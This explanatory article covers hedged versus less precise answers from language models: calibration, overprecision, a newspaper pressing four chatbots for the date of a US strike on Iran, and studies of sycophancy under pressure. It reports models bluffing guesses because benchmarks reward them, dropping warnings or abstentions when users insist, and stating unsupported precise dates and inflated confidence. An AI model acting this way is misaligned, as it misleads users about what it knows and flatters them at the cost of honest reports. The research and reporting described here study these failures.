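# Hedged and precise answers from language models: what caveats and stated confidence do to a specific claim

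## What is the difference between a hedged answer and a less precise one?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that have learned from a large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People regularly ask chatbots for things the model has no sure way of getting right, such as a stranger's birthday, the date of an old concert, or the day a rumoured event will happen. An answer can show this uncertainty by hedging, which means naming a date with a warning ("probably 10 June, though this could change"), or by being less precise ("some time in June").

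In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) reviewed the psychology of hedged and less precise answers and noted that researchers have usually studied them separately. Some study a probability attached to a single outcome ("2 mm of rain is likely"), and others study ranges ("we will have 0–4 mm of rain"). Everyday English calls both hedging, but they change a claim in quite different ways.

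### One question, four kinds of answer

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot when a closed library will reopen. "10 June" is a more specific answer than "the week of 8 June", which is more specific than "June". *Specificity* is how much a claim narrows the possibilities; psychologists also call it precision, or grain. A *date-level claim* names a calendar day, past or future. *Stated confidence* is how much certainty the answer expresses, in words or as a probability.

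A *hedge* is wording that lowers the speaker's commitment to one claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". A *disclaimer* is a general warning that isn't attached to a particular claim, like the line "AI can make mistakes" beneath a chat window. *Caveat* covers hedges, disclaimers and stated conditions. *Coarsening* makes the claim itself less precise so that it is more likely to be true, for example by replacing "10 June" with "June".

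Specificity and confidence can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | "The library reopens on 10 June." | "It's probably 10 June, but I'm not certain." |
| Coarse | "The library reopens in June." | "It might reopen in June." |

The two columns differ in how strongly the speaker commits to the claim, while the two rows differ in the claim itself. In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk argues that someone who flatly states that the library reopens on 10 June signals that they know it, and that a hedge cancels this signal without changing the answer. Part of his evidence is that "How do you know?" is a natural challenge to the flat statement but an odd one to "It's 10 June, I think". The effect also depends on the question. If somebody asks "Might it reopen on 10 June?", then "Yes, it might" is an unhedged answer to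 a question about possibility.

Some sources use "hedge" more loosely. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), an evaluation of how language models communicate risk, defines hedging language as words that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" and "possibly". Of these, only "somewhat" changes the claim itself. Prince and colleagues named this distinction in 1982, calling hedges that change a claim's content approximators and those that leave it unchanged shields. Gribanova and Gaidukova applied the scheme to interviews and political speeches in *Hedging in different types of discourse*. Although "around 10 June" sounds like a hedge, it is an approximator that makes the claim slightly less precise, because it also allows the 9th and the 11th.

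*Reliance* means that a reader accepts an answer or acts on it. A reader who books a day off work for 10 June relies on the date, even if they would say in a survey that nobody should trust a chatbot.

### Why the day can never be likelier than its week

In the library example, the model might give a probability of 12% to 10 June (its most likely single day), 45% to the week from 8 to 14 June, and 80% to June as a whole.

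The order of these figures follows from what Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the extension rule. Bar-Hillel and Neter (2012), in *How Alike Is It? versus How Likely Is It?*, state it for subsets: if A is a subset of B, the probability of A cannot exceed that of B. If the library reopens on 10 June, it also reopens that week. The week's 45% is the 12% for 10 June plus 33% for the other six days, an average of 5.5% each. The remaining 23 days of June share 35%, about 1.5% each, and the other 335 days of the year share the last 20%. No day's probability can be negative, so adding days cannot lower the total.

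People can still judge a specific claim to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked others how many seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. The median guesses were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth place. The more detailed description made examples easier to recall, and the students judged frequency by that ease. An exact date may well seem more likely than "some time in June" for the same reason, since it is easier to picture, but the experiment did not test that.

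Verbal hedges do not fit these three percentages neatly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, which Teigen reproduces, defines "likely" as 66% or more, "about as likely as not" as 33–66%, and "unlikely" as 33% or less. June is therefore likely, the week is about as likely as not, and 10 June is unlikely, even though it is the most likely single day. "Probably 10 June" would be a poor description of this model's numbers, because they imply an 88% chance that the library opens on another day. Teigen objects that such scales assume only two outcomes, whereas in a raffle where everyone holds one ticket, an "even chance" is far below 50%. With 365 possible days, "likely" can mean either more likely than not or only more likely than any other day.

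All of this assumes that the stated percentages can be trusted. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out to be true. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Hedges in words can also be poorly calibrated. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors and overconfidence in language models, examined the hedges that models add unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging did indicate a higher chance of error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The wording scored 0.56 as a way to tell wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

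### What a coarser claim gives up

If the month is so much safer than the day, why not always answer with the month, or the year? Because the safer claim tells the reader less, and it is possible to say how much less. Take a year in which every day is equally likely to begin with. A claim that allows *n* of the 365 days then carries

information = log₂(365 / *n*) bits,

where each bit halves the possibilities. "10 June" carries about 8.5 bits, the week 5.7, and the 30 days of June 3.6. Going from the month to the day gains almost five bits and costs 68 percentage points of probability. The even spread is a convenience, of course. A reader who already knows that the builders are nearly done has ruled out most of the year and learns less from any of the three answers.

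A hedge appears nowhere in that formula. "Probably 10 June" names one day out of 365, exactly as "10 June" does.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) applies a more general version of this idea, taken from philosophy, to language models. Each way the world might be is a possible world, and a claim commits the speaker to the real world being in some set of them. "10 June" commits the speaker to the worlds in which the library opens that day. "June" commits the speaker to a larger set, which also includes the worlds in which it opens on any other day that month. The paper treats declining to answer as commitment to the set of all possible worlds, which cannot be wrong but carries no information. On this reading, giving a less precise answer and refusing to answer differ only in degree.

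Jiang and colleagues prefer coarse claims to hedged ones, and they build a method that coarsens a model's answers automatically. They object that nobody can say exactly what "I guess" means, and that a number is not much better, since "I think there is an 80% chance" may report how sure the model is without matching how often such answers are correct. The objection is fair, but a coarse answer can't replace a hedged one, or the reverse, because each leaves out something different. "June" alone omits that 10 June is the best single guess, while "10 June, 12%" doesn't show whether the other 88% lies in the same month or is scattered over the autumn.

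### Accuracy against informativeness

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster did much of the early work on how people balance accuracy against informativeness. Their *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) reports three experiments in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. The rankings fitted a model in which people trade off the two, with coarser estimates being more accurate but less informative.

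In one example, respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the right answer was 159. When asked which estimate was better, 90% chose "140–150", preferring a narrow range that just missed the answer to a correct one that was too wide to tell them much.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) measure error relative to the precision the speaker claimed. The normalized error is (*t* − *m*) / *g*, where *t* is the truth, *m* is the midpoint of the range and *g* is its width. If the truth is 159, the estimate "120–140" is off by about 1.5 times its width, and "130–132" is off by 14 times its width. The absolute errors are almost the same, but the speaker who said "130–132" claimed far more precision and so did far worse on this measure. A claim that gives an exact date is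 an extreme case of a narrow range, at least in ordinary conversation, where a day is about the smallest unit anyone uses to date an event.

The 1997 paper also studied how people make estimates. In one study, 44 students at the University of Chicago answered 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. They chose how precise to be, using scales that went from one covering the whole range to one requiring a single year, and were told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. In a second study, 43 other participants had to give ranges they were 95% sure of, and these contained the truth only 43% of the time.

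*Coverage* is the share of ranges that contain the true value, and *overprecision* is giving ranges too narrow for the confidence claimed. The students in the second study were very overprecise. The median student would have had to make every range 17 times as wide for 95% of them to contain the true value. A range of 200–260 million for the population of the United States, for example, would have to span more than a billion people.

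Yaniv and Foster doubt that this is simply a failure of judgment. They argue that in conversation a range indicates how large an error to expect, and the data support this reasonably well. People who gave wider ranges did make larger errors, and a student who named a decade was typically off by between zero and twenty years, hardly ever by a century. Yaniv and Foster add that a listener can reward an informative answer immediately but can reward accuracy only once the truth is known. This explains the casual answers to a friend well. It is a weaker defence of the second group, whose "95%" was untrue at face value, whatever their motive. They were explicitly told to be 95% sure, but their ranges were not significantly wider than the others'.

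Similarly, people who are unsure of what they remember either withhold the answer or give a coarser one that is unlikely to be wrong (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002). Sometimes no answer is both specific enough and likely enough to be right. Suppose the person asking about the library needs at least the right week, and the person answering wants to be at least 75% sure but is 80% sure of June and only 45% sure of the week. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position, who know little about the matter, often lower their own standard of confidence and give the informative answer. They can avoid doing so if "don't know" is an option.

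The way developers test language models creates a similar pressure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess of "10 June" earns 0.12 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues compare the result to students bluffing in an exam, who write "September 30" when they could honestly say only "Sometime in autumn".

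### A birthday and a military strike

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. A blind guess at the day has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while the less precise answer "autumn" would have been correct and still given about two bits of information.

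Even an obscure birthday is a settled fact. Somebody has a record of it, and a model that can search the web may be able to find it. Any uncertainty about the date comes entirely from the speaker's lack of knowledge. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and it is the subject of the review by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The date of a future military strike is not yet settled, and even the people planning the strike may change their minds. Uncertainty that comes from how events will turn out is called aleatoric. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* points out that researchers have studied people's reactions to uncertainty about the future much more than their reactions to uncertainty about facts.

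Ordinary usage partly reflects the difference. Teigen describes a study by Ülkümen and colleagues, which found that, in two volumes of the *New York Times*, words like "sure" and "confident" appeared more often with knowable past events, while "chance" and "likelihood" appeared more often with numbers and outside evidence.

A reader who doubts a birthday can look for the record at once and correct the answer, while a reader who doubts a forecast can examine the evidence behind it but has to wait to see whether the date was right. Whether the library reopens on 10 June or on the 11th, that one outcome won't show whether 12% was the right figure, because calibration can only be judged over many claims.

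The library question involves both a fact and a future event. The council's announced opening date is a fact, probably on its website, but the library could open later if the builders run late. If a chatbot answers only "10 June", the reader can't tell whether it is reporting the announced date or predicting when the library will actually open.

### The forms a caveat takes

A caveat can be a word, a percentage, a range, a condition or a disclaimer. Words are the most common choice and leave the most room for interpretation. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes the sentence "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", which is hedged but still gives an exact date. Five people rated the confidence it expressed on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings ranged from 45 to 65. A percentage ("10 June, about 12%") removes that variation, although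 readers may still disagree about what the number refers to.

A range is a borderline case between a hedged answer and a less precise one. "10 June, give or take three days" gives a best guess but widens the claim to seven days. "7 to 13 June" covers the same days without a best guess, so it is simply a less precise answer. Speakers can also state how likely the range is, as in Teigen's "0–4 mm of rain is very likely". Separate experiments examine how readers interpret narrow and wide ranges.

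Conditions differ from all of these. "10 June, if the roof passes inspection" makes no claim about what happens if the roof fails, so a failed inspection would not make the sentence false. Unlike "probably", the condition also tells the reader what to watch for. Models seem to rarely state conditions when they should. *Wrong with Confidence* asked models questions that lacked a necessary piece of context, so any direct answer had to assume something. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated the assumption or mentioned the gap before answering.

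A disclaimer is the easiest caveat to add and the least informative. The same "AI can make mistakes" appears under a date to which the model assigns a 12% probability and under the date of Christmas.

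## What happened when chatbots were pressed for the day of a US strike on Iran?

In late February 2026 the United States was building up its forces around Iran while negotiating with its government. President Trump had given Tehran about 10 to 15 days from 19 February to make a deal, and the next talks were due in Geneva on the 26th. On 25 February The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, reported asking four chatbots to "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran" and then pushing each one to narrow its answer. The chatbots were Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

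### Four routes to a date

Claude at first refused to name a day. It answered that nobody, including the decision-makers, could know it yet and that any date would be made up. It refused again when the newspaper repeated the question. In a follow-up, it listed scenarios with odds. The most likely, at roughly 40–45%, was a limited strike on nuclear and military sites followed by a pause and more diplomatic pressure. It put the period of highest risk in early to mid-March. After one more prompt, it answered Saturday 7 March or Sunday 8 March.

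The 40–45% applies to a type of strike, and the Post gives no probability for the weekend. The weekend's probability should have been much lower than that for the longer period. If "early to mid-March" means the first fifteen days, and the risk was even across them, any two of those days carry only 2/15 of the period's risk, or about 13%. Narrowing the forecast from fifteen days to two also adds nearly three bits of information, although Claude had learned nothing new about the military plans.

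Gemini first gave a list of diplomatic triggers, including Iran's written response and the end of Trump's deadline. The Post later ran it in "deep research" mode, in which a chatbot reads many sources before it answers. Gemini then gave an "exact window" from the evening of 4 March to the evening of 6 March, and said the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night, when stealth bombers work best and cruise missiles are harder for defenders to see. By the extension rule, this detail can't have made the forecast more likely to come true, though it may well make the forecast sound better informed.

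ChatGPT first answered 1 March, Israel time, with a danger window to 6 March. These dates match Trump's deadline exactly, since they are the tenth and fifteenth days after 19 February. After a long deep-research run, ChatGPT changed its answer to 3 March, US time, and noted that this might already be 4 March in Israel.

Grok answered 28 February both times. In the first run, it forecast a limited US strike on that day, tied to the outcome of the Geneva talks. The second run used a beta version that reportedly had four agents working at once. Its answer opened with the caveat that it could not predict the exact day with certainty, then gave 28 February again, provided that Geneva produced no meaningful breakthrough. It added that a breakthrough or a stopgap deal could change the date, escalation by proxy forces could bring the strike forward, and political resistance in Washington could push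 it into early March.

Grok's second answer gave the same date as its first, with a much longer caveat. The caveat made the answer hard to fault, because it mentioned that the strike could come earlier, later or not at all.

| Chatbot | Shortest period in its first answer | Shortest period in its last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | Two days (7–8 March) |
| Gemini | None | 48 hours (4–6 March) |
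| ChatGPT | One day (1 March) | One day (3 March) |
| Grok | One day (28 February) | One day (28 February) |

The Post concluded that the answers became more specific the harder it pushed, even though "nothing in the real world became clearer". That is true of Claude and Gemini, but ChatGPT and Grok had named a single day from the start. Their later answers also named a single day, with longer caveats.

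### The strike and the headlines

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February. According to a follow-up article in The Jerusalem Post, the claim that Grok had "predicted" the date spread online within minutes, partly because Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, where people were already sharing news of the strikes. Musk joined in that day. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Reacts As Grok AI Predicted February 28* (2026) embeds his post, which reads "Prediction of the future is the best measure of intelligence". Republic World's more sceptical *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?* (2026) says he wrote that Grok had "predicted the future accurately", but those words do not appear in the embedded post.

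The press accounts mostly kept some of Grok's caveats in the text and left them out of the headline. Emre Çıtak's headline on the technology site Dataconomy was *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026), while his article quotes the Geneva condition. Mint's *Did Grok predict US attack on Iran?* repeats Grok's caveat that the day was uncertain, but also states that the chatbot "accurately predicted" it. Al Bawaba's *Which AI app was able to predict exact date of Israel-US attack* (2026) describes Grok as "asserting" that the attack would come on Saturday, then says in the next sentence that the date was subject to change. It also says the other three chatbots had pointed to 5–15 March, which made Grok look more exceptional than it was, although the same article later reports that ChatGPT gave 1 March and Gemini gave a window starting on 4 March.

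Besides the date, Grok had forecast a *limited US* strike. The actual attack was a joint operation with Israel, which announced it first, and it killed Iran's supreme leader. Trump called it "large-scale" and "sustained", according to LatestLY. The Geneva condition seems to have been met, since LatestLY reports that the negotiations broke down on 26 February. A fair headline would have had to include the correct date, the satisfied condition and the wrong description of the attack.

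According to the Post's follow-up, Reuters quoted an Israeli defence official who said planners had set the launch date weeks in advance. If so, the date was secret but already set on 25 February, and Claude was wrong to say that even the decision-makers didn't know it, although the planners could presumably still have called the operation off. Claude's conclusion that a chatbot couldn't know the date was still reasonable, because public reports supported different dates. Reuters had also cited a senior US official who didn't expect all American forces to be in place until mid-March, and a forecaster who relied on that would have picked a later date than Grok did.

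*AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the exercise as a hazard rather than an incident, on the grounds that the answers had done no harm but could plausibly lead to misinformation or escalation. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view.

### How likely was a lucky hit?

Between them, the chatbots named eight different days: 28 February and 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 March. Suppose the strike was certain to come in the 20 days from 26 February to 17 March, and was equally likely on each of them. The chance that it would fall on one of the eight was

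8 / 20 = 40%.

So a newspaper that ran this exercise had a 40% chance of being able to report that at least one chatbot had named the right day, while the chance for Grok alone was 5%. If the attack had begun on 3 March, the newspaper would have reported that ChatGPT was right.

The 40% depends on what counts as a hit. Counting only each chatbot's last answer removes 1 March and leaves seven of the 20 days, or 35%. Including ChatGPT's whole danger window adds 2 March and raises the figure to 45%. The 40% also assumes that a strike was certain to happen within those 20 days. If there was only an even chance of one, it falls to 20%.

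The calculation's least realistic assumption is that every day was equally likely. Trump's deadline and the Geneva talks made some days more likely than others, and the chatbots were using the same news. If the nine days from 28 February to 8 March shared 70% of the probability equally, the eight days the chatbots named would have had a 62% chance of including the right one. The Post made the same point, writing that a tense news cycle leaves only a few plausible windows and that one of the models picked the right one.

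A hit should still raise one's opinion of Grok a little. If, for example, a skilled forecaster had a 20% chance of naming the right day and a guesser had a 5% chance, someone who had thought it 10% likely that Grok was skilled should now think it about 31% likely. That calculation considers only Grok. Anyone asking whether chatbots in general can predict the date of a military strike also has to count the other three, which all missed.

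### Does pressure make models more specific?

The exercise is weak evidence about the effect of pressure. It involved one question, and the follow-up prompts differed between chatbots. The later answers often came from a different mode, such as deep research or Grok's beta version, which could have changed the answer even without pressure. The Post did not publish full transcripts. Chatbots also give different answers when a question is repeated, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, so ChatGPT might have moved from 1 March to 3 March anyway. Nobody measured how readers interpreted the dates or the caveats.

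A controlled study puts the same question and the same pressure to every model. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the Post's exercise. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user says. In one of several tasks, the researchers gave eight models 25 questions with no known answer. Twelve were about objects that do not exist, and 13 were about real things that nobody has measured, such as the exact number of stars in the galaxy UGC 7582. The user first asked only the question, then insisted three times on a precise value ("exactly 49 billion stars"), more directly each time.

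The models ended up asserting the user's figure in 8.0% of conversations, excluding those where they had endorsed it before being pressed. Qwen3.5-397B and Claude-Sonnet-5 never did, while Gemini-3-Flash did so in 35.6% of its conversations.

Pushing more than once made little difference. Across all the study's tasks, which also included facts, puzzles and personal choices, 84.0% of the concessions that lasted to the final reply first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. Appeals to authority or emotion worked no better than plain repetition. Claude's behaviour in the Post's exercise was unusual by comparison, because it resisted a second request and later named a weekend.

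The 8.0% doesn't measure how often a model will invent a date on its own. In this experiment the user supplied the number and the model only had to agree, whereas the Post's chatbots had to produce a date themselves. A model might reject a made-up figure and still offer an estimate when asked for one, particularly if its training rewarded guessing. The models in the experiment also ran without step-by-step reasoning, unlike a chatbot in deep-research mode.

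Models do seem to give up refusals more easily than answers. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. Here too, the user supplied the options. In one condition, the user suggested only wrong diagnoses, one after another, so the model should have kept answering "none of the above". On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, the share of correct abstentions was 32.4 percentage points lower than when all the options were shown at once. When models had a correct answer to defend, the drop was 16.4 points. Models that gave up an abstention were about as likely to accept a wrong suggestion as a right one, so a switch was weak evidence that the new answer was correct.

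Models sometimes change an answer when a user questions it without giving a reason. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4–11% of cases after the user asked "Are you sure?". Pressure can also make a model decline to answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an insistent user made one model, gpt-oss, decline 41.3 percentage points more often when the evidence was neutral. The user was asking the model to confirm a claim, and the study counted "I can't confirm that" as declining, so the wording of the request may explain much of the rise.

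How a model responds to pressure probably also depends on what the user objects to. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent 60 models scripted conversations with four increasingly insistent user messages. In one conversation, the user wants to sign a five-year shop lease at three and a half times last month's revenue and demands, "just tell me it's going to work". Parikh counted a model as folding if it endorsed the plan or took back its warning, and in 40% of the folds on the lease, the model took back the warning without endorsing the plan. This user objected to the caution itself, whereas the Post asked for a narrower date and got narrower dates with the caution kept or even extended. Newer models folded less often in Parikh's study, and folding had a rank correlation between −0.64 and −0.69 with a public index of model capability.

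Long conversations don't necessarily make models sound more confident. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked stated confidence over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions, while that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed overall. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), hints that carried no information often didn't change confidence significantly. Grok's more cautious second answer is compatible with these findings, although neither study included a user demanding precision.

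The deep-research runs also raise the separate possibility that reading more material makes a model more likely to commit to an answer. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested this without any pressure from the user. It asked 12 models questions such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days, and let them answer with a probability, search for more information, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54.0% of the time when also given a full panel of market indicators. In a further test, a panel of invented figures raised the rate from 24.5% to 36.8%, almost as much as real data did (37.6%).

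The effect came mainly from a few of the models, and four of the 12 never answered, regardless of what the panel contained. The models that did answer did not become much more confident. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the 54.0% fell to 7.5%. The extra data mostly led models to give a forecast near 50% instead of none.

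## Do models state less confidence when their answers are more precise?

A model that gives an 80% chance that an event happened in June cannot coherently give more than 80% to 10 June. A direct test would ask a model, in separate conversations, how sure it is of the day, week and month of the same event, and check whether its stated confidence falls as the claim gets more specific. None of the closest studies did exactly this. GRANOLA, a question set that accepts answers at several levels of detail, has suitable questions, but its scores measure the answers, not the model's confidence in them.

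Researchers have studied this question indirectly. Some fixed the confidence level and measured how wide a range the model gave. Others fixed the answer and asked how sure the model was of it, or checked whether words like "probably" appeared where the model's answers were unstable.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested ranges with a benchmark called FermiEval. Its questions come from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³) or how many pounds of ants there are on Earth (about 10¹¹). The answer is always a power of ten. For each of 500 test questions, the model had to give a range between two powers of ten, such as 10¹² to 10¹⁴, that it was 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% sure contained the answer.

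The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model from xAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. Their 99% ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence made little difference, although being 99% sure instead of 90% sure normally requires a wider range. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level.

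Coverage is easy to cheat on, since "between 1 January and 31 December" covers every date in the year. Epstein and colleagues therefore also used the Winkler interval score, which dates from 1972 and penalises both width and misses:

score = width of the range + (2 / α) × distance by which the range missed

Here α is the share of misses that the confidence level allows, so it is 0.10 for a 90% range and 0.01 for a 99% range. A lower score is better.

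Suppose a model gives 8 to 12 June, a width of four days, as its 90% range for the library's reopening date, and the library reopens on 15 June. The range missed by three days, and each day adds 2 / 0.10 = 20 points, so the score is 4 + 60 = 64. The range 1 to 30 June would have scored 29 for its width, with no penalty for error. If the library had reopened on 10 June, the narrow range would have scored better, with 4 against 29. At the 99% level, each day of error adds 200 points, so the same three-day miss scores 604.

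The formula rewards honest ranges. Moving one end of the range outwards by a day always adds one point for width, and it removes 2/α points if the truth lies beyond that end. The move therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of the truth lying beyond that end is more than α/2. At the 90% level, a forecaster gets the best expected score by leaving a 5% chance on each side, as a 90% range is supposed to do.

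FermiEval measures error in powers of ten rather than days. At the 99% level, GPT-4o-mini averaged 238 penalty points, with 200 points added for each power of ten by which a range missed the answer. Only 36% of its ranges missed, so unless the ranges were very wide, the misses must have averaged about three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand. A few questions with enormous answers may explain much of that average, because the benchmark allows answers up to 10¹⁰⁰.

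Epstein and colleagues then adjusted the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They took 500 other questions with known answers, measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range, and found the distance that 99% of the answers stayed within. They added that distance to both ends of every new range. Coverage rose to about 99%, and the average score across the three models fell from 293 to 119, a drop of 59% (the figure in the paper's abstract is 54%).

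The repair has two limits that matter for dates. It adds the same amount to every range, whether the model had a lot of relevant information or none, so it corrects the average without showing which answers are unreliable. It also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which is reasonable for quiz questions from one competition but not for the date of a military strike.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the ranges were so narrow because models neglect the tails, the unlikely values at either end. In their "perception tunnel" hypothesis, the model's evidence supports a wide spread of answers, but each time it answers, it uses only a slice of that spread and treats the slice as the whole. If the slice holds two thirds of the probability, a "99%" range inside it covers only 0.99 × 2/3 = 66% of the total probability, and a "90%" range covers 60%. This would explain why coverage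 stays between 60% and 70% however much confidence the user asks for.

Another result in the paper fits this account. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text before it writes anything. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers could read the probabilities of different powers of ten and build ranges directly from them.

| Confidence requested | Coverage of the ranges the model wrote | Coverage of the ranges built from its probabilities |
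|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The ranges implied by GPT-4o-mini's own probabilities were much wider than the ranges it wrote, but they weren't better at every confidence level. At 90%, their Winkler score was worse (33.3 against 27.9 for the written ranges) because the penalty for the extra width was larger than the penalty avoided by missing less often.

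### Confidence that adds up to more than 100%

A model can state less confidence in each day in June than in June as a whole and still be incoherent. Suppose someone asks it separately whether the library reopens on 9, 10, 11 and 12 June, and it says it is 60% sure of each date. The library reopens only once, so the four figures should total no more than the model's confidence in June, which can't exceed 100%, but they total 240%.

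Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found this pattern in multiple-choice questions. They tested six open-weight models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark with four options per question. They inserted each option in turn into the conversation as if the model had just chosen it, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but their average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on whether the researchers asked for a percentage, a phrase from "very low" to "very high", or a true-or-false verdict whose probability they measured.

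The totals were lower, at 135% to 243%, when the same options appeared as a user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this difference an ownership bias. Across the three methods, models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the gap was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under two points for the larger Llama. GPT-5.2, the one commercial model they tested, had gaps of 8 to 22 points.

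The researchers propose that a model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it had good grounds for writing it. That sign was uninformative in the experiment, because the researchers had planted the answers. It is slightly more informative in ordinary use, where the model did choose the answer, but the same gap appeared on questions without answer options.

This result is compatible with the finding that models changed their answers for insistent users, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can overstate its confidence in an answer when asked for a number and still abandon that answer when a user keeps objecting.

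Someone who gets a date from a chatbot and then asks "How sure are you?" in the same conversation is using the setup that produced the most inflated confidence figures. Presenting the date as somebody else's claim should give a lower figure, although the totals stayed above 100% even then. Dates also leave much more room for this kind of error than four options do, since a model that gave only 1% to each day of the year would total 365%.

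### Do hedging words match the model's confidence?

Chatbots rarely give a percentage unless asked, so most readers can judge a model's confidence only from its wording. To test whether that wording is accurate, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on how the model describes itself. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) asked the model the same question 20 more times and had a second model check how many of the new answers supported each claim in the original one. If three of the 20 agree that the library reopens on 10 June and the other 17 give different dates, the model's internal confidence in 10 June is 15%.

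The second model also rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. For a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

"The library reopens on 10 June" has a decisiveness of about 1, so if the model's internal confidence is 0.15, the answer's faithfulness is about 0.15. If "It might be 10 June" has a decisiveness of 0.3, its faithfulness at the same confidence is 0.85.

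Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, on ten sets of questions. They gave each level of internal confidence equal weight when averaging faithfulness, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answered without hedging even when their repeated answers disagreed.

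Telling the models to express uncertainty helped somewhat. With the best instruction for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, still below the roughly 0.67 that a model would score by choosing its level of decisiveness at random. Liu and colleagues had more success with longer prompts that told the model to reflect on its own confidence, improving faithfulness by up to 61%.

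Agreement between repeated answers is an imperfect measure of confidence and does not measure truth. A model that gave the same wrong birthday 20 times would count as fully confident. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, so it would count as very unsure of each.

Repetition would also make it easy to run the missing test on days and months. The same 20 answers give figures for 10 June, for that week and for June as a whole. Those figures can't break the extension rule, because every answer that names 10 June also names a day in June. A researcher could then ask the model to state its confidence at each level and compare that with the figures from repetition.

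Models might still use hedges consistently in their own way. If a model wrote "probably" when it was about 70% confident and "possibly" when it was about 40% confident, a regular user could learn what each word meant, even if other people use those words differently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence, again measured from repeated answers, across all sentences containing that hedge.

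Average internal confidence was similar across different hedges. On a typical set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hedges also changed meaning from one subject to another. Predictions of GPT-5's internal confidence based on its hedges would have been off by an average of 11 percentage points for new questions of the same kind and 26 points for questions from a different set.

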